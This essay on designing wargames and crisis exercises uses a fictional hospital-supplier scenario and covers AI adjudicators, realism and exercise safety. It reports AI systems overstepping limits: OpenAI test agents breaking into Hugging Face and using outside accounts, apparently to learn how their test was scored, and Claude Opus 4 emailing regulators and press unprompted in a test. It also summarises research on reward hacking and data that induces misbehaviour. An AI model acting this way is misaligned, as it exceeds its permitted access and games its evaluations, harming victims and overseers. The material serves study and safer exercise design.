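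They would not cancel out for the players. Suppose one adjudicator rules that the hospitals get their theatre lists ready but the newspapers find out, and another rules that the lists fail but the story stays quiet. Each adjudicator has let one of the supplier's two plans succeed, but the managers in the first game spend the next turn dealing with journalists, while those in the second spend it cancelling operations.

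How a panel combines its answers also matters. Four models once gave targets of 14, 11, 17 and 12, but they also added different amounts to the roll. Once Epstein accounted for those additions, the chances of success were 50, 65, 65 and 75 per cent, which are closer than the targets alone suggested. Asking each panel member for a single probability, as the hospital game does with its five experts, avoids the problem.

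The panel departed from the published rule on between 9 and 11 per cent of actions whether the spread among its members was narrow or wide. He had expected its rulings to be least reliable where members were furthest apart. A narrow spread therefore shouldn't be taken as reassurance. However, this compares the panel with the rule and not with a second run of the panel, so it doesn't settle whether widely spread rulings are less stable. The models could also answer that they weren't sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings.

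### Consistent and wrong

A fixed rule produces consistent results, but they can all be wrong. The RAND simulation that undervalued aircraft at night produced the same wrong result for students for years. Epstein's rule added points for pros and resources, which raised the average chance of success from the players' estimate of 58.5 per cent to 74.3 per cent. Each extra pro a player lists improves the odds, whether or not the argument is any good.

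Agreement between models doesn't prove they are right either. In a separate medical benchmark that Epstein runs, eight AI systems gave the same wrong answer to one question, and an AI auditor accepted that answer even though the primary source contradicted it.

His experiment can't show which rulings were right, because the exercise has no correct answers and no people ruled on the same actions. He plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing what the models decided. Some rulings in the hospital game could be checked more directly, for example by timing a clerk comparing bookings with medical records.

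The experiment has other limits. All nine games came from one scenario, and much of the text recurred from game to game. The second runs came six weeks after the first, so the companies may have changed their models in between. The models also knew less than a human umpire, who would have followed the whole game. And because the script was set in advance, changing a ruling in the first month had no effect on what anyone tried in the second. In a live game it would, so the figures apply to single rulings, not whole games. Epstein's company also sells wargames and could benefit if more people adopted these methods.

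### Which findings changed

Changed rulings matter most if they change what the sponsor concludes, so Epstein worked out which rulings produced each of the four published findings. Two findings depend on an event that happens when a running total, which many actions raise or lower, crosses a threshold. The other two depend on whether one particular action succeeds.

| Event | Rulings it rests on | Games, published rule | Games, six AI adjudicators | Games, four second runs |
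|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release condition wins adoption | 190 | 9 of 9 | 9 | 8 to 9 |
| Lab gives investigators access | 76 | 3 of 9 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| New agents resume the work | 15 | 6 of 9 | 6 to 9 | 6 to 7 |
| Investigators admit the weakness | 11 | 8 of 9 | 7 to 8 | 7 to 8 |

The finding about the new agents was the least stable. Although nothing about the agents had changed, they took up their predecessors' work in six of nine games under the published rule and in all nine under the panel. A reader's summary might change from "often" to "always".

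When Epstein ran four of the adjudicators again, three produced fewer resumptions than they had the first time. Without these second runs, it would have been easy to conclude mistakenly that the published figure was cautious, because in the first runs every adjudicator that changed this finding made the agents resume more often.

He hypothesizes that findings resting on few rulings are easier to overturn, but four findings can't do much to confirm this. The lab's decision rests on 76 rulings and the investigators' admission on 11, yet each changed by one game under two of the six adjudicators. How close a total is to its threshold must matter too, because one that only just crosses can fall short after one or two changes, however many rulings went into it.

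### Five ways a model could mislead a sponsor

Language models already take part in official games. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), published in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes how people played open-ended wargames alongside or against characters that language models controlled. In their position paper, Matlin and Riedl argue that such games are dangerous because a model's words can determine both what a character attempts and what then happens. They name five failure modes, which might look as follows in the hospital game.

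| Failure mode | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | The ministry has already decided to seek the power to disconnect suppliers, and cites the AI's game as independent support |
| Adjudication opacity | The model rules that six hospitals fail to disconnect, and nobody can establish why |
| Role collapse | The model playing the gang becomes as reasonable as the model playing the ministry |
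| Escalation through adjudication | The gang moves two bookings, and the model rules that a whole hospital stops operating |
| Failure of strategic imagination | The hospital director has surgeons phone their own patients, and the model treats this as a routine announcement |

Because of these dangers, Matlin and Riedl demand an auditable safety case before such a game informs policy. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, and outsiders must be able to check it. A good score on an ordinary benchmark wouldn't be enough. For now, they would use open-ended wargames to stress-test AI systems that influence decisions, rather than to inform policy.

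The best defense of AI adjudicators is that people have most of the same faults. Sponsors used wargames to legitimize their own decisions long before language models existed, and Downes-Martin's complaint about dominant adjudicators was about people. Adjudication can also cause escalation without a language model, as in Payne's nuclear games, where simulated accidents caused two of the three all-out wars. If every human-run game needed an auditable safety case, few would inform policy. An AI adjudicator can at least rule on the same action again, which is how Epstein found that it contradicts itself.

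According to War Room (2026), seminars at the US Army War College began using language models to speed up adjudication after fixed rules gave mixed results. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that generative AI allows shorter games and many more of them, whereas a single expensive game tends to drift towards the worst case.

Running more games doesn't correct a mistake that all of them share. If a model's rulings wrongly treat hospitals as unable to work on paper, 200 runs would repeat the error and make the result look well supported. Defense One (2025) considers AI relatively sound for familiar topics, where people can cross-check the results, but riskier for unfamiliar questions, which are already risky without it. By this sensible standard, the ministry could let a model rule on theatre lists, since a theatre manager would notice a bad ruling. It should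 not let a model decide how escaped agents respond to a disconnection, because nobody in the room could tell whether the ruling was good.

Designers can also limit what the model decides. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes a text-adventure game that divides the referee's job into three parts. One model translates the player's words into an operation from a short fixed list. Ordinary code then checks the operation and changes the state of the game. A second model describes the change to the player, and may add descriptive detail but no new fact that the player could act on. A program scans the descriptions for such facts. The log keeps the player's words, the operation the first model proposed and the one the code accepted. Putting the rules in code also stops a persuasive player from arguing the referee out of them.

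In the hospital game, a manager might type "cut everyone off by six". The first model would propose disconnecting all 40 hospitals at 18:00, and the code would look up the ten minutes on the state sheet. The second model could mention a worried nurse, but not that the agents had gone quiet. Anyone who disputed the result could find the step where it went wrong. But this design leaves less room for surprise. The game's list of operations may not include surgeons phoning their patients, for example, so a person should handle any action that doesn't fit.

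### Checking the hospital game's rulings

Most of Epstein's checks also work for human adjudicators and need little more than a good log. Suppose the ministry has finished eight runs, in which the control team made 120 rulings. The team read 40 of them off the state sheet and used judgement for the other 80.

The control team picks 40 of the 80 rulings at random to be judged again. For each one, a second adjudicator, who wasn't in the room, receives the state sheet, the players' order, the log up to that point and the original die roll, but not the original ruling. The first adjudicator also judges the same 40 again a few weeks later, in a different sequence. That person will remember some of the answers, so the result will understate how much their rulings vary. An AI adjudicator can do its second run the same afternoon.

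**Reporting disagreement.** If the second adjudicator changes six of the 40 outcomes, the disagreement rate is 15 per cent. With so few rulings, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 29 per cent, and the ministry should publish that range. It should also report how many changes went each way. Six successes changed to failures would mean the second adjudicator is stricter, while three changes each way would leave the pass rate the same and mean the adjudicators disagree about which plans work.

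**The ministry should count the rulings behind each conclusion.** It might conclude that nobody knew who could order the disconnection, which depends on no rulings because the players argued about it before the control team had decided anything. It might also conclude that managers reconnect early once the newspapers have the story. This depends on eight rulings, one in each run, about whether the newspapers found out. The second adjudicator should rule on all eight, including any that weren't in the sample. If that adjudicator decides two of them differently, the ministry doesn't know what the managers in those runs would have done, and it has only six runs left for the comparison.

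Wargame designers should publish an adjudication statement, Epstein's name for a short account of how someone graded an AI evaluation or refereed an exercise. The example here fills in his eight items with invented figures.

| Item | Hospital game |
|---|---|
| Method | Fixed rules for theatre lists, which the adjudicator may overrule with a written reason. Dice and the median of five estimates for the newspapers. Designers chose in advance whether the agents survive disconnection |
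| Adjudicator | A former hospital emergency planner. For a model: exact version, settings and the software that runs it |
| Instructions | Full text of the rules and any prompt, and the order in which the adjudicator saw the actions |
| Disagreement with another adjudicator | 6 of 40 outcomes |
| Share that depended on judgement | 80 of 120 rulings |
| Outside audit | Two theatre managers reviewed 20 rulings and disputed three |
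| Rulings behind each conclusion | Unclear authority: none. Early reconnection: eight |
| Disagreement with itself | 4 of 40 outcomes |

The full prompt is worth publishing because a single line can change a model's judgement. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) found that all 20 models it studied became less willing to start a war when told they were being tested for alignment. Telling the adjudicator that it is taking part in a safety exercise might similarly affect how it rules on a risky plan.

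Epstein filled in the statement for his own experiment but had to leave gaps, because he hadn't recorded the exact model versions or temperature settings and no person had audited the rulings. Nobody can recover such details afterwards, so the control team should start the statement before the first run.

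## Deciding how realistic the game must be

Careful adjudication can't fix a game so unlike a real incident that players make different decisions than they would in one. But making everything realistic is expensive, and extra detail can do harm. *High-fidelity simulation in healthcare education* warns that learners may lose concentration when a scenario is too ambitious. Designers therefore have to work out which parts of the game must be realistic.

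Simulation designers call a simulation's resemblance to reality *fidelity*. *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* argues that people often define the word badly and sort simulations into "high" and "low" fidelity, even though some features may need to be lifelike and others not. For example, people can learn to reach a blood vessel using ultrasound by practising on a chicken breast, which looks nothing like a patient but has the right physical properties for the task.

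### Four kinds of realism

Designers can separately choose how realistic to make the technical detail, the information each player has, the players' authority and incentives, and the time pressure. In a hospital game, they might give players perfect copies of server logs but let the ministry official give orders that no real official could give.

Technical detail seems to matter least. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, two short cards changed what teams did, although neither explained how the attack worked. Some technical facts, such as the three days needed to reconnect the hospitals, do matter because they determine the consequences of a decision.

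The same experiment is the best evidence that information matters, because only the cards differed between teams. A briefing that tells the managers things they would not really know can therefore easily produce a false result.

The evidence on authority and incentives is indirect. Green's role-players forecast real decisions fairly well with little more than a short description and a role to defend. This suggests that conflicting interests matter more than lifelike surroundings, although Green was testing the effect of interaction and did not vary how realistic the roles were. The European cabinets' arguments over their national champion also depended on the state having funded it.

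We know least about time pressure. Payne's players behaved differently when they had deadlines, but they were AIs, and their scenarios also changed. For decisions after an intrusion, the order of events probably matters more than how many minutes players get. The hospital managers should have to vote before the investigators can name a culprit, whether the vote takes 40 minutes or a whole afternoon.

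A designer with a limited budget should therefore spend it first on who knows what and who can order what, then on the sequence in which answers arrive, and last on technical detail. None of these studies compared all four kinds of realism, so this ranking is a judgement.

### What experts and participants can tell designers

In *Expert-derived recommendations for designing and facilitating tabletop crisis exercises*, Wallace, Bollfrass and colleagues report that experts agreed fidelity was not essential to a discussion-based exercise. Nor was the explicit use of decision-making tools. The experts considered clear objectives, good facilitation and a good debriefing critical. The study surveyed 16 researchers and practitioners using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before each new round. They listed 40 features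 in the first round and reached consensus on 29 after two more rounds.

This gives limited support for keeping the hospital game simple. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a Delphi study can establish only what experts agree on, and that researchers often mistake such agreement for proof that something works. Wallace and colleagues chose the method partly because exercise design is hard to test experimentally. One of the 12 authors is Dan Epstein, whose company sells wargames.

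The experts were also judging exercises that help organisations learn. Such an exercise can teach people to keep a contact list up to date even if the crisis is absurd, but a ministry that wants to know how managers would behave needs more realism in some respects. "Fidelity" is also a broad word. Two experts could both call it inessential when one was thinking of mock news broadcasts and the other of legal powers.

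The experts disagreed about how much say the sponsor should have, how actively facilitators should take part, and how far to hold responders accountable. Accountability affects incentives directly, since a hospital director who will have to explain her vote to colleagues has more reason to be careful than an anonymous player.

*Innovating Cyber Defense with Tactical Simulators for Management-Level Incident Response* (Gernhardt, Groš and Gledec, 2025) describes a compromise on technical detail. Specialists usually train on a *cyber range*, a practice network where they do real technical work in real time. Managers who join them spend much of the exercise waiting. Gernhardt and colleagues instead used a commercial simulator that works out the result of each technical task without anybody performing it. A manager assigns a task to a virtual technician, and the program checks whether the technician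 has the necessary access and time, then reports the result. The staff can speed up or slow down the clock.

They planned their exercises by breaking each goal into "essential questions", each requiring one decision or judgement. They assigned every question to a role and wrote an event to prompt an answer. They modelled in detail only the systems these questions involved, because they found that too much technical detail distracted managers from making decisions. In the hospital game, "who tells the hospitals?" would be an essential question for the supplier's managers, and the surgeon's note would be the event.

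The final version was used in two exercises with the same scenario and a simulated network of 500 objects, such as computers and routers. Croatian officers and officer candidates defended a model of their own military network. Student volunteers from the University of Zagreb then defended an anonymised copy. Gernhardt and colleagues report that participants got better at following procedures, communicating between teams and understanding the chain of command. The researchers also had trouble setting the pace and the level of technical difficulty, particularly when one team attacked and another defended.

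They say that a simulated network takes a few weeks to build if the organisation has an inventory of its equipment, whereas tabletop exercises typically take three to six months to prepare and cyber ranges can take years. This comparison makes their method look slightly faster than it is, because the few weeks cover only building the network, while the three to six months cover all the preparation for a tabletop exercise.

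After both exercises, participants could fill in a questionnaire. Their answers can reveal confusing instructions or a role with nothing to do, but not whether anyone would handle a real incident better. Because both groups used the simulator, the answers also can't show whether it taught more than a paper briefing would have. Comparing the officers with the students doesn't help much either, because they differed in both experience and knowledge of the network. The problem is common. The *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* lists questionnaires among the usual ways of evaluating disaster exercises, along with debriefings and written tests.

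The ministry could get better evidence by giving half its groups a technical annex and the other half only the one-page briefing. If both halves ask for the same evidence and disconnect about equally often, the annex isn't worth writing.

### What happened after the Hugging Face intrusion

Designers can also compare their assumptions with a real case. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come mainly from the two companies' accounts.

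| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion, removes the agents, rebuilds the affected machines and starts replacing login credentials |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion. It has already told law enforcement and brought in outside forensic specialists |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
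| 19 July | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI to unexpected behaviour by its own agents. It sees no connection with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection, tells Hugging Face, stops the test and starts rebuilding its own systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly takes responsibility |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down all work with the family of research models involved. They find and shut down one more copy on 29 July |
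| 28 July | OpenAI says the agents also used four accounts on four other services, and that it is notifying the services' owners |
| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed technical account. OpenAI names its outside advisers and investigators |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, publish theirs |

Both companies had an interest in looking competent, but their accounts agree on the order of events. The anonymous sources in Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) describe the same order. They said that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and somebody had alerted the FBI.

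Hugging Face used AI to sort through its security warnings and then to reconstruct what the agents had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the reconstruction took hours instead of days. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own computers. A designer working only from imagination could easily miss an obstacle like this, and it would make a good inject for the hospital game.

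OpenAI's monitoring tools had already raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, they took the affected system offline and made repairs, and testing resumed two days later. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

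The attribution on 20 July depended on both companies, and neither could have been nearly as sure of it alone. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two because of the intrusion. It had also seen, in its own evidence, an OpenAI server's name and an outside account that OpenAI had just traced to the agents.

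### Which assumptions held

| Question | What the games assumed | What happened in July 2026 | Did the assumption hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first? | Everyone in Robot Insurgency, since the attack had killed people | The victim, days before the agents' developer | No |
| How long did attribution take? | A week in Robot Insurgency | Nine days from the start of the intrusion | Roughly |
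| How reliable was the evidence? | Unclear in Robot Insurgency's first turn, conclusive in its second | Strong on whose agents they were, weaker on what they wanted | Partly |
| Who held the evidence? | Mainly the developer in the European sessions | The developer and the victim each held part | Partly |
| Did governments lead? | Yes, in the RAND and European exercises | No, the two companies did | No |

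Robot Insurgency was right that victims might not know whom to blame, but the uncertainty in the real incident was of a different kind. Hugging Face knew by 16 July that AI agents were responsible, but it didn't know whose they were. It suggested that someone had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used a model that anyone can download. In fact, the agents came from a leading American company's tests of its own models. RAND's players were right to ask whether an attack by an agent was deliberate or accidental.

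The evidence about motive was less reliable than it first appeared. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that all the evidence pointed to agents intent on finding the solutions to their test. Five weeks later, METR and Redwood Research told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Unlike the Long Game Project's exercise, a game in which investigators settle who, how and why in one briefing would miss this change in the explanation of motive.

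The European officials' dependence on the developer looks realistic. METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's request, covered only 7 to 13 July and relied on about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Their report still corrected the company's first account of the motive, so evidence can be useful even when the developer selects it.

Governments appear little in the public record of the response. Hugging Face reported the crime, and House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive on 31 July, ten days after the company had taken responsibility. By then, Hugging Face's chief executive had met OpenAI's executives and asked for details of the attack to be released and for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. Covino, Mittelsteadt and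 O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, think the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in American state laws, so the public learned what the companies chose to disclose.

RAND's exercises could reasonably put officials in charge, since a government could hardly leave an attack as deadly as Robot Insurgency's to two companies. But designers of games about smaller incidents shouldn't do so by default. In the hospital example, the designers should find out whether the law requires the supplier to tell the ministry anything. European rules require many essential organisations to report serious incidents, so the answer may depend on the country.

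The case makes the hospital game's unsuspecting clerk more believable, because people at OpenAI also saw early signs and didn't recognise what they meant. It also suggests a new role card for a technology company that doesn't know its agents have reached the supplier during a test. In the first turn, the company could phone the supplier as a worried customer.

One case can't validate a game, however closely the game resembles the July incident. With five assumptions to compare, one or two may match by luck. RAND allowed a week for attribution, which would have looked far too long if OpenAI had recognised its agents after the alert on 27 June. The case is also unusual because the victim was an AI company with its own AI-based defences, the developer admitted responsibility, and the two cooperated. The incidents that go worst may be ones that nobody detects or discloses, and those can't be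 used to check a game.

The comparison also covers only the situation, not the decisions people made in it. To test whether the game predicts decisions, researchers would have to recruit players who hadn't heard of the incident, tell them what each company knew on each date, and compare their choices with the real ones. They would need to repeat this with many incidents, as Green did with his eight disputes. If a game was written after July 2026, its resemblance to the case can't count as a success, because the designers could have copied the case.

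### A pilot test

Experts who review a scenario will nearly always find something implausible. If the designers fix every problem the experts raise, they will spend most of their time on details that happen to bother a specialist. A pilot test can show which complaints matter.

1. Recruit six players who do the same jobs as the real ones, and three or four experts from different fields. None of them should take part in later runs.
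2. Have each expert read everything the players will receive and mark every implausible item without consulting the others. For each one, the expert writes down what they would expect instead and whose decision it might affect.
3. Run the first turn without telling the players about the marks. A notetaker records which facts they mention when they decide, and which ones they stop to dispute.
4. Afterwards, describe each correction to the players and ask what they would have done differently.
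5. Fix the items that would have changed a decision. List the others, with the reason for leaving them alone.
6. Run the corrected version with a second group, then make no more changes.

In the hospital game, the marked items might include these:

| Item the expert marked | What the expert would expect | Would it change a decision? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sample error message has the wrong layout | The layout of a real product | No, since nobody in the room uses it | Leave it |
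| The ministry official agrees to a disconnection on the spot | She would have to phone a superior, who might take an hour to answer | Yes, the supplier might act without her | Fix it |
| The supplier's managers meet without a lawyer | A lawyer would ask them to delay any public statement | Yes, the statement might come a day later | Add a note from the lawyer |
| The investigators' company has an unlikely name | A more ordinary name | No, although the players joked about it | Leave it |

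The designers shouldn't settle these questions by majority vote. If only one of the four experts has negotiated a hospital contract, the other three will probably miss a mistake about contracts. Security specialists may well mark the most items because they know so much about one part of the game, even though that part matters least to the players.

Step four relies on people guessing how they would have behaved, which they do poorly. When an item takes a lot of work to fix and the players disagree about it, the second group can play with the original version and a third with the correction. Comparing two groups can't prove that the item makes no difference, but if the groups use the disputed fact differently in their arguments, the designers have good reason to fix it.

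An implausible item can also harm the game even when no decision depends on it. If the players spend ten of their 40 minutes arguing about whether a company would store its bookings that way, they have ten fewer minutes to decide about the hospitals. The designers should treat that lost time as if it had changed a decision and fix the item, even if every player says afterwards that it made no difference.

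## Keeping the exercise from causing harm

An expert who marks an item as implausible usually has a more plausible version in mind, and that version may be more dangerous. For example, if a security specialist objects that the supplier would have noticed the agents within a day, the obvious correction is to explain how they stayed hidden. After a few such corrections, a game designed to leave out the intrusion could describe much of it.

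The designers can instead correct the effect by writing that the supplier's monitoring raised no alarm before day nine, and ask the specialist only whether that is possible. The supplier, its software and the hospitals should also be fictional. If the briefing named a real scheduling product and stated that agents had altered its bookings unnoticed, some readers might look for the weakness and one might find it.

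Designers of biosecurity exercises work in much the same way. In February 2022 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, ran a tabletop exercise about an outbreak of Akhmeta virus among cattle in the fictional country of Andoriban. The virus spreads to people and causes a pandemic with 2.2 billion cases and 120 million deaths. Investigators eventually learn that a rival state, Manria, started the outbreak as an attack on agriculture. NTI's public summary includes the totals and the reasons the culprit was hard to identify, but leaves out how Manria obtained the virus or infected the cattle. The 22 senior participants didn't need those details, because they were discussing how the world should investigate outbreaks of unknown origin.

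Before anyone prints the papers for the hospital game, a specialist who didn't write them should read them all together, including the role cards, any AI prompts and the control team's notes. Details that are harmless separately can be revealing in combination. For example, a reader who sees a repair time in one document and a list of affected machines in another may be able to narrow down how the agents got in. The reviewer marks what to cut and suggests an effect to describe instead, but shouldn't write down why a sentence is dangerous, because the explanation could be just as dangerous.

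### When players supply the method

Even when the exercise papers leave out details of how to carry out an attack, a player can still supply them. Suppose the group disconnects the hospitals and the supplier's head of engineering says, "That won't keep them out. If I were them, I'd..." She is trying to help and may be right, but within two minutes six people and a notetaker could have a workable plan for attacking a hospital supplier.

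At the start, the facilitator can extend the adversary player's effects-only rule to everybody. The head of engineering could then say she expects the agents back within a day, and the control team could rule on that.

Somebody must also have the authority to stop a discussion that breaks the rule. The security specialist is the obvious choice, because a facilitator may not recognise a dangerous detail until the player has finished explaining it. The specialist should interrupt with a phrase agreed in advance, such as "let's take that as an effect", and give no reason, because saying "stop, that would actually work" confirms the method for everyone in the room.

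The specialist's yes-or-no answers can cause the same problem. If a player proposes five ways back into the network and the specialist answers each one, the players leave with a list of which ones would work. The specialist should therefore judge only effects, such as whether the agents could return by tomorrow.

The notetaker leaves the method out and writes, "Engineering expects the agents to return within a day. Discussion stopped at 14:35. Control team ruled that they could return." The note keeps what the analysts need, including the interruption, which may have affected the group's decision. An audio recording would include the method, so the control team should either not make one or have the specialist edit it before anyone else hears it. Software that runs an AI player also saves every word by default. The model may produce a method that nobody asked for, so the specialist should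 check those files as well.

When a player describes what seems to be a real flaw in a real product, the specialist should report it privately to the company that makes the product.

### A drill that reached the public

On the morning of 13 January 2018, a drill led to a false emergency alert on phones in Hawaii about an incoming ballistic missile. The alert told people to seek immediate shelter and ended "THIS IS NOT A DRILL", according to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC)'s *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*.

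*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) sets out the FCC's early findings. The night supervisor at the state's emergency agency wanted to run an unannounced drill for the incoming day shift. The day supervisor mistakenly thought the drill was for the night shift and wasn't there to oversee it. At 8:05 the night supervisor phoned the officers on duty, posing as US Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle came from the script for a real attack, including the words "this is not a drill".

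One officer later reported hearing those words but not the word "exercise". At 8:07 this officer opened a menu that listed real and test alerts together, chose a real one and clicked "yes" on the confirmation prompt. Test alerts brought up the same prompt. No second person had to approve the alert.

The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so Wiley couldn't rule out that the officer had known it was a drill and picked the wrong item by accident. In its final report, the FCC accepted the officer's account, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The others who heard the recording understood that it was an exercise, so McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told senators that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert.

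The agency's director told the governor at 8:09 that the alert was false, but the agency didn't send a correction to phones until 8:45. It had never planned for a false alert. In those 36 minutes, staff called broadcasters and county officials, posted on social media, and met to discuss which type of message to use for a correction. The governor didn't share the agency's notice on Twitter until 8:24, because he didn't know his password.

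The hospital game has no alert system, but its messages could still reach people who aren't playing. The hospital director might photograph the note about the missing patients and send it to her deputy, who starts ringing surgeons. Every message and page of each inject should therefore include the word "exercise", and nothing in the text should contradict it. The FCC recommended dropping "this is not a drill" from exercises, according to WLRN's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018). Players also need a phrase for a real emergency, such as a colleague collapsing, and the script should never use it.

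The designers should also tell the players' workplaces in writing when the game will take place. Wiley found that other emergency agencies normally schedule their drills and keep surprise ones for special circumstances, and the hospital game gains nothing from surprise. In case a game message reaches people outside the exercise, the control team should draft a correction beforehand and know who can send it through the same channel.

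Any computer used in the game should be separate from the supplier's and hospitals' real systems. A copy of a booking screen is safe only if clicking on it can't change a real booking.

AI players need stricter limits, because a model with working tools may use them in ways nobody planned. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a test in which testers placed the model in a simulated drug company and told it to act boldly in service of its values. The model found evidence of fraud and used its mail tool to write to American regulators, copying in a news organisation, before the simulated user could intervene. The fraud was fictional, but the addresses were at real organisations, and a working mail tool would have sent them an accusation about invented deaths.

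Playing the ransom gang involves writing alarming messages, so a model in that role should have no mail account, web access or other tools, and should only return text. A member of the control team then reads the text, adds the exercise label and passes it to the players. This review delays each message, which rarely matters when a turn lasts 40 minutes.

### Real weaknesses in a fictional game

The supplier is invented, but the people playing its customers and regulators do real jobs. When the hospital director objects that her staff haven't run a clinic on paper in ten years, she may be describing the hospital where she works. Over eight runs, the notes could show which hospitals would struggle most and at what hours nobody senior can be reached, which would be useful to a criminal.

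The notetaker can reduce the danger by keeping two files. The first records what the group decided and why, in terms of the fictional hospitals. The second lists anything that seems true of a real workplace, and goes only to people who can fix it. If a conclusion depends on the second file, the public version can state the weakness in general terms ("some hospitals have not practised working on paper") without naming the hospitals.

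### Transcripts as training data

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, so a published transcript in which AI agents hold hospitals to ransom may end up in a later model's training data. Turner's *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025) argues that a model trained on predictions that AI will have bad goals may become more likely to adopt them. A forum post, *Consider keeping your threat models private*, warns that publishing descriptions of AI threats could make AI systems more likely to carry them out. If that is right, designers of AI wargames have a reason to keep their records private even when no human reader could misuse them.

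Several experiments have tested the idea. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote documents describing a Claude model that often reward hacks, meaning it scores well on a task without doing what the user wanted. The documents discussed this behaviour but didn't demonstrate it. Training on them raised one model's rate of reward hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent. Documents that described the opposite lowered it to 3.5 per cent. Later, more realistic training removed nearly all of the worst effects, but some weaker ones remained.

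Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small models from scratch. About 1 per cent of one model's training text consisted of invented documents about AI systems misbehaving. When choosing between a good and a bad action, this model chose the bad one 51 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for a model trained without those documents. On questions that the documents hadn't been written around, both models scored 40 per cent. After the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the model trained on the extra documents behaved better than the one trained without them. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and two-option questions can't show how a model would act with real tools.

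Larger models have shown less effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents. The differences tended to disappear after reasoning training, and there was no significant difference overall in tests where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. *Social Priors* (2026) used misaligned-AI text from Tice and colleagues on a 32-billion-parameter model. The text did not cause the antisocial behaviour that text about AI users had caused in the same kind of model.

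The most worrying result comes from *Story Imprinting* (2026), which trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character is insulted and starts giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model then gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. No character in the stories was an AI. Models also picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled a helpful assistant. If this carries over to wargames, a polite scheduling program that quietly turns against hospital staff may be a worse influence than an openly hostile robot.

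The amount of text helps to show how far these results apply to a single game. If the ministry published eight transcripts of 20,000 words each, they would contain roughly 210,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of text about misbehaviour, some 26,000 times as much, and found a modest effect. The 100 harmful stories contained at most about 100,000 words, fewer than the ministry's transcripts, but they had an effect because they made up 1.7 per cent of a small, specialised training set. They would have been a tiny share of a training set drawn from the whole web.

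One hospital game is therefore very unlikely to change how a general-purpose model behaves. The risk is greater if a company trains a model on wargame transcripts to make it a better adversary player. That company shouldn't then use the same model as an assistant.

Published transcripts have already caused a smaller problem. Anthropic found that about 150,000 transcripts from an experiment on AI deception had entered Claude Opus 4's training data without the instructions that explained the fictional setting. An early version of the model behaved as if the fiction were true and referred to instructions from the experiment that nobody had given it. Anthropic largely removed this behaviour with further training and considers a wider effect on the model very unlikely. But Anthropic could no longer rely on tests related to that experiment when assessing the model.

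The ministry could spoil its own game in the same way, because a model that has read the role cards and transcripts may recognise the scenario, which makes it a poor choice for later runs. The statement that everything is fictional belongs at the top of every file and in the text of each turn. If it appears only on the download page, it will get separated from the transcripts.

Anthropic now adds *canary strings* to the transcripts it publishes. These unique codes let developers find a document and leave it out of training, but they work only if developers look for them. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce one, which suggests that text containing it got into their training data. Google chooses to filter out test material by other methods. The ministry should still add a code, since doing so takes almost no effort, but keeping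 full transcripts off the open web is more reliable.

### When fiction seems to come true

People can also misread an exercise as a prediction. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held Event 201 with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation on 18 October 2019. The tabletop exercise featured a fictional coronavirus pandemic, and a real coronavirus began spreading in China within months. Viral stories then claimed that health experts had predicted it would kill 65 million people. Snopes' *Did Health Experts ‘Predict’ New Coronavirus Could Kill 65 Million People?* found that claim to be false.

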